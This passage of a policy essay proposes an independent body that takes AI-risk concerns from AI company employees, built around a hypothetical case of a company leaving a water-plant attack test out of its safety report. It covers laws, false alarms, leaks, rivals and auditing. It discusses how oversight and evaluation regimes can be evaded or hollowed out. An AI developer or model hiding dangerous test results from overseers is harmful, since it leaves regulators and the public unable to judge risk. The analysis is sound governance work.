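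Such a law would provide the regulator this design needs at the eighth step. However, none of the five principles provides a channel for employees. Ruth's company would have to assess its model, but the people writing the assessment could leave out the water plant test, as they did in the safety report.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't. He argued that compliance costs are fixed, so a big company with one family of models can absorb them, but the many businesses that build small custom models can't. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability to discipline AI companies instead of requiring official approval.

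Sacks has a point about fixed costs, and Anthropic would gain if the rules kept out new competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, has a similar suspicion from the opposite political side. He favours regulation, but observes that Amodei's company is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and objects to letting the industry police itself. Neither argument is strong against a recipient body that covers only the largest developers, because most of its costs to a company arise only after someone has reported a concern. A revenue threshold would exempt the small firms Sacks worries about, but also some dangerous models, since people can download a small model and strip out its safeguards.

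Legal liability can usefully add to the body's powers, but it is a poor substitute for them. It compensates victims only after the harm, and a company can't fully pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. To make their case, victims would also have to find out about a test result that the company had kept secret.

State laws reach roughly the fifth step. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires them to report within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. The test at Ruth's company hurt nobody, so it would probably not count as an incident under the California or New York law. An auditor under the Illinois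 law might find it, but perhaps not for months.

Congress could go further or undo some of this. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft by Senate negotiators would let Washington block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, such a law could abolish a recipient body that California had created. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto AI regulation. The body should therefore be able to work without an eighth step for some years.

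### False alarms and leaks

In the earlier example of 1,000 concerns, two reviewers upheld 26, of which about ten were not grave. If the body recommended a six-week pause for all 26, and each pause cost $60 million, the needless pauses would cost about $600 million. This is a serious objection to recommending a pause as soon as two reviewers agree. It is much weaker if the body first asks for a repeat of the test, which would take a few days' work and catch many of the mistakes.

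Each higher step also gives more people access to confidential information. At the 1% yearly risk per person assumed earlier, adding 20 officials to the panel of seven would raise the yearly chance of at least one leak from about 7% to 24%. To limit this risk, the body should name one or two officials at the regulator who may receive its reports. Even a statement without details may lead attackers to probe the company's newest model. When the danger is a flaw that outsiders could exploit, the body should first give the company a few days to repair it, unless people are already being harmed.

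### Rivals and resentful employees

A company that pauses alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay shows that a leading company can pause for six weeks when it chooses the timing. Accepting a pause of that length two weeks before a release would be harder.

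Rivals also affect whether a pause does any good. If a competitor were about to release an equally dangerous model, the chance that pausing Ruth's model would prevent an attack might fall from 50% to 20%. The pause would then prevent an expected loss of $40 million, which is less than its cost. When several models are likely to share a danger, the body should therefore make the same recommendation to every company at once. It can do this only with companies that have signed up, and as Amodei wrote of self-regulation, one company's defection is enough to put the public at risk. This is a good argument for a statute.

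The body can't do the same with Chinese companies. Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with strict export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and better protection against theft. That may preserve an American lead through a short pause, but it is less convincing for a pause of a year, and the panel should count the lost lead as one of the pause's harms.

Some employees will try to use the body against a manager or a project they dislike. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that letting any employee stop a training run invites sabotage, and offers an alternative in which staff can only request a pause, which others must review quickly. The recipient body would follow this alternative. An angry employee could make the company spend time answering questions, but the body would not recommend anything until the experts had reproduced the danger or found other evidence of it.

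### A body that reassures the public while doing little

The hardest objection to answer is that the body's existence might make things worse. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay by someone who wants to prevent extinction from superintelligent AI, argues that outside testing, the AI safety community's flagship project, ended up helping AI companies. A recipient body could also help them if they mentioned it in their safety reports and the public took its silence as good news.

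VandeHei and Allen relay a report that in late 2026 many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released. If an independent body had been taking concerns then and had published nothing, outsiders could not have told whether no one had brought it this concern, it had disagreed with the concern, or the companies had ignored the body.

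The body can reduce this risk by regularly publishing how many concerns it upheld, how many deadlines companies missed and how many recommendations they rejected. Its contracts should forbid companies from citing the absence of a public statement as evidence of safety. If a company rejects two recommendations on grave concerns within a year without adequate reasons, the body should announce that it can no longer help that company's staff. Insiders could then decide whether to take their concerns elsewhere, and the company would lose any credit it had gained from taking part.

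### Who audits the body?

The auditor should come from outside both the body and the industry. In California, the state auditor could conduct the audit every two years or appoint a firm to do it, changing firms after two audits. The source officer would first remove names from the files.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, lists conditions for an evaluator's independence. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it. The evaluator should disclose its conflicts of interest, keep full editorial control, and accept no payment that depends on its findings. An auditor could check in a few days whether a body that receives risk concerns meets these conditions.

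Checking the body's judgment is harder. The auditor should read a random sample of both upheld and rejected concerns, because any danger the body missed will be among the rejections. The auditor could also submit invented concerns whose correct answers it knows. If the body judged 36 of 40 correctly, its estimated accuracy would be about 90%, with a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points. A test of that size could expose a careless body but not distinguish a good one from a very good one. The invented concerns would have to be realistic, and the auditor would have to tell the body they were invented before it contacted a company.

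The auditor should also test how well the body protects its sources. It could show someone who knows a company well the questions that the body sent to that company, and ask that person to guess who had come forward. If such guesses were right much more often than chance, the body would need to write vaguer questions. Former insiders could tell the auditor in confidence whether they had suffered retaliation.

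Even the body's published figures could identify Ruth if they showed "one concern from one company", so the body should combine the figures for all companies and, if the numbers are small, for more than one year. Five years after a case closes, when the model is probably obsolete, the body could publish the case records, including its reasons, with the names and any dangerous methods removed. Other researchers could then judge whether it had been right about the water plants.
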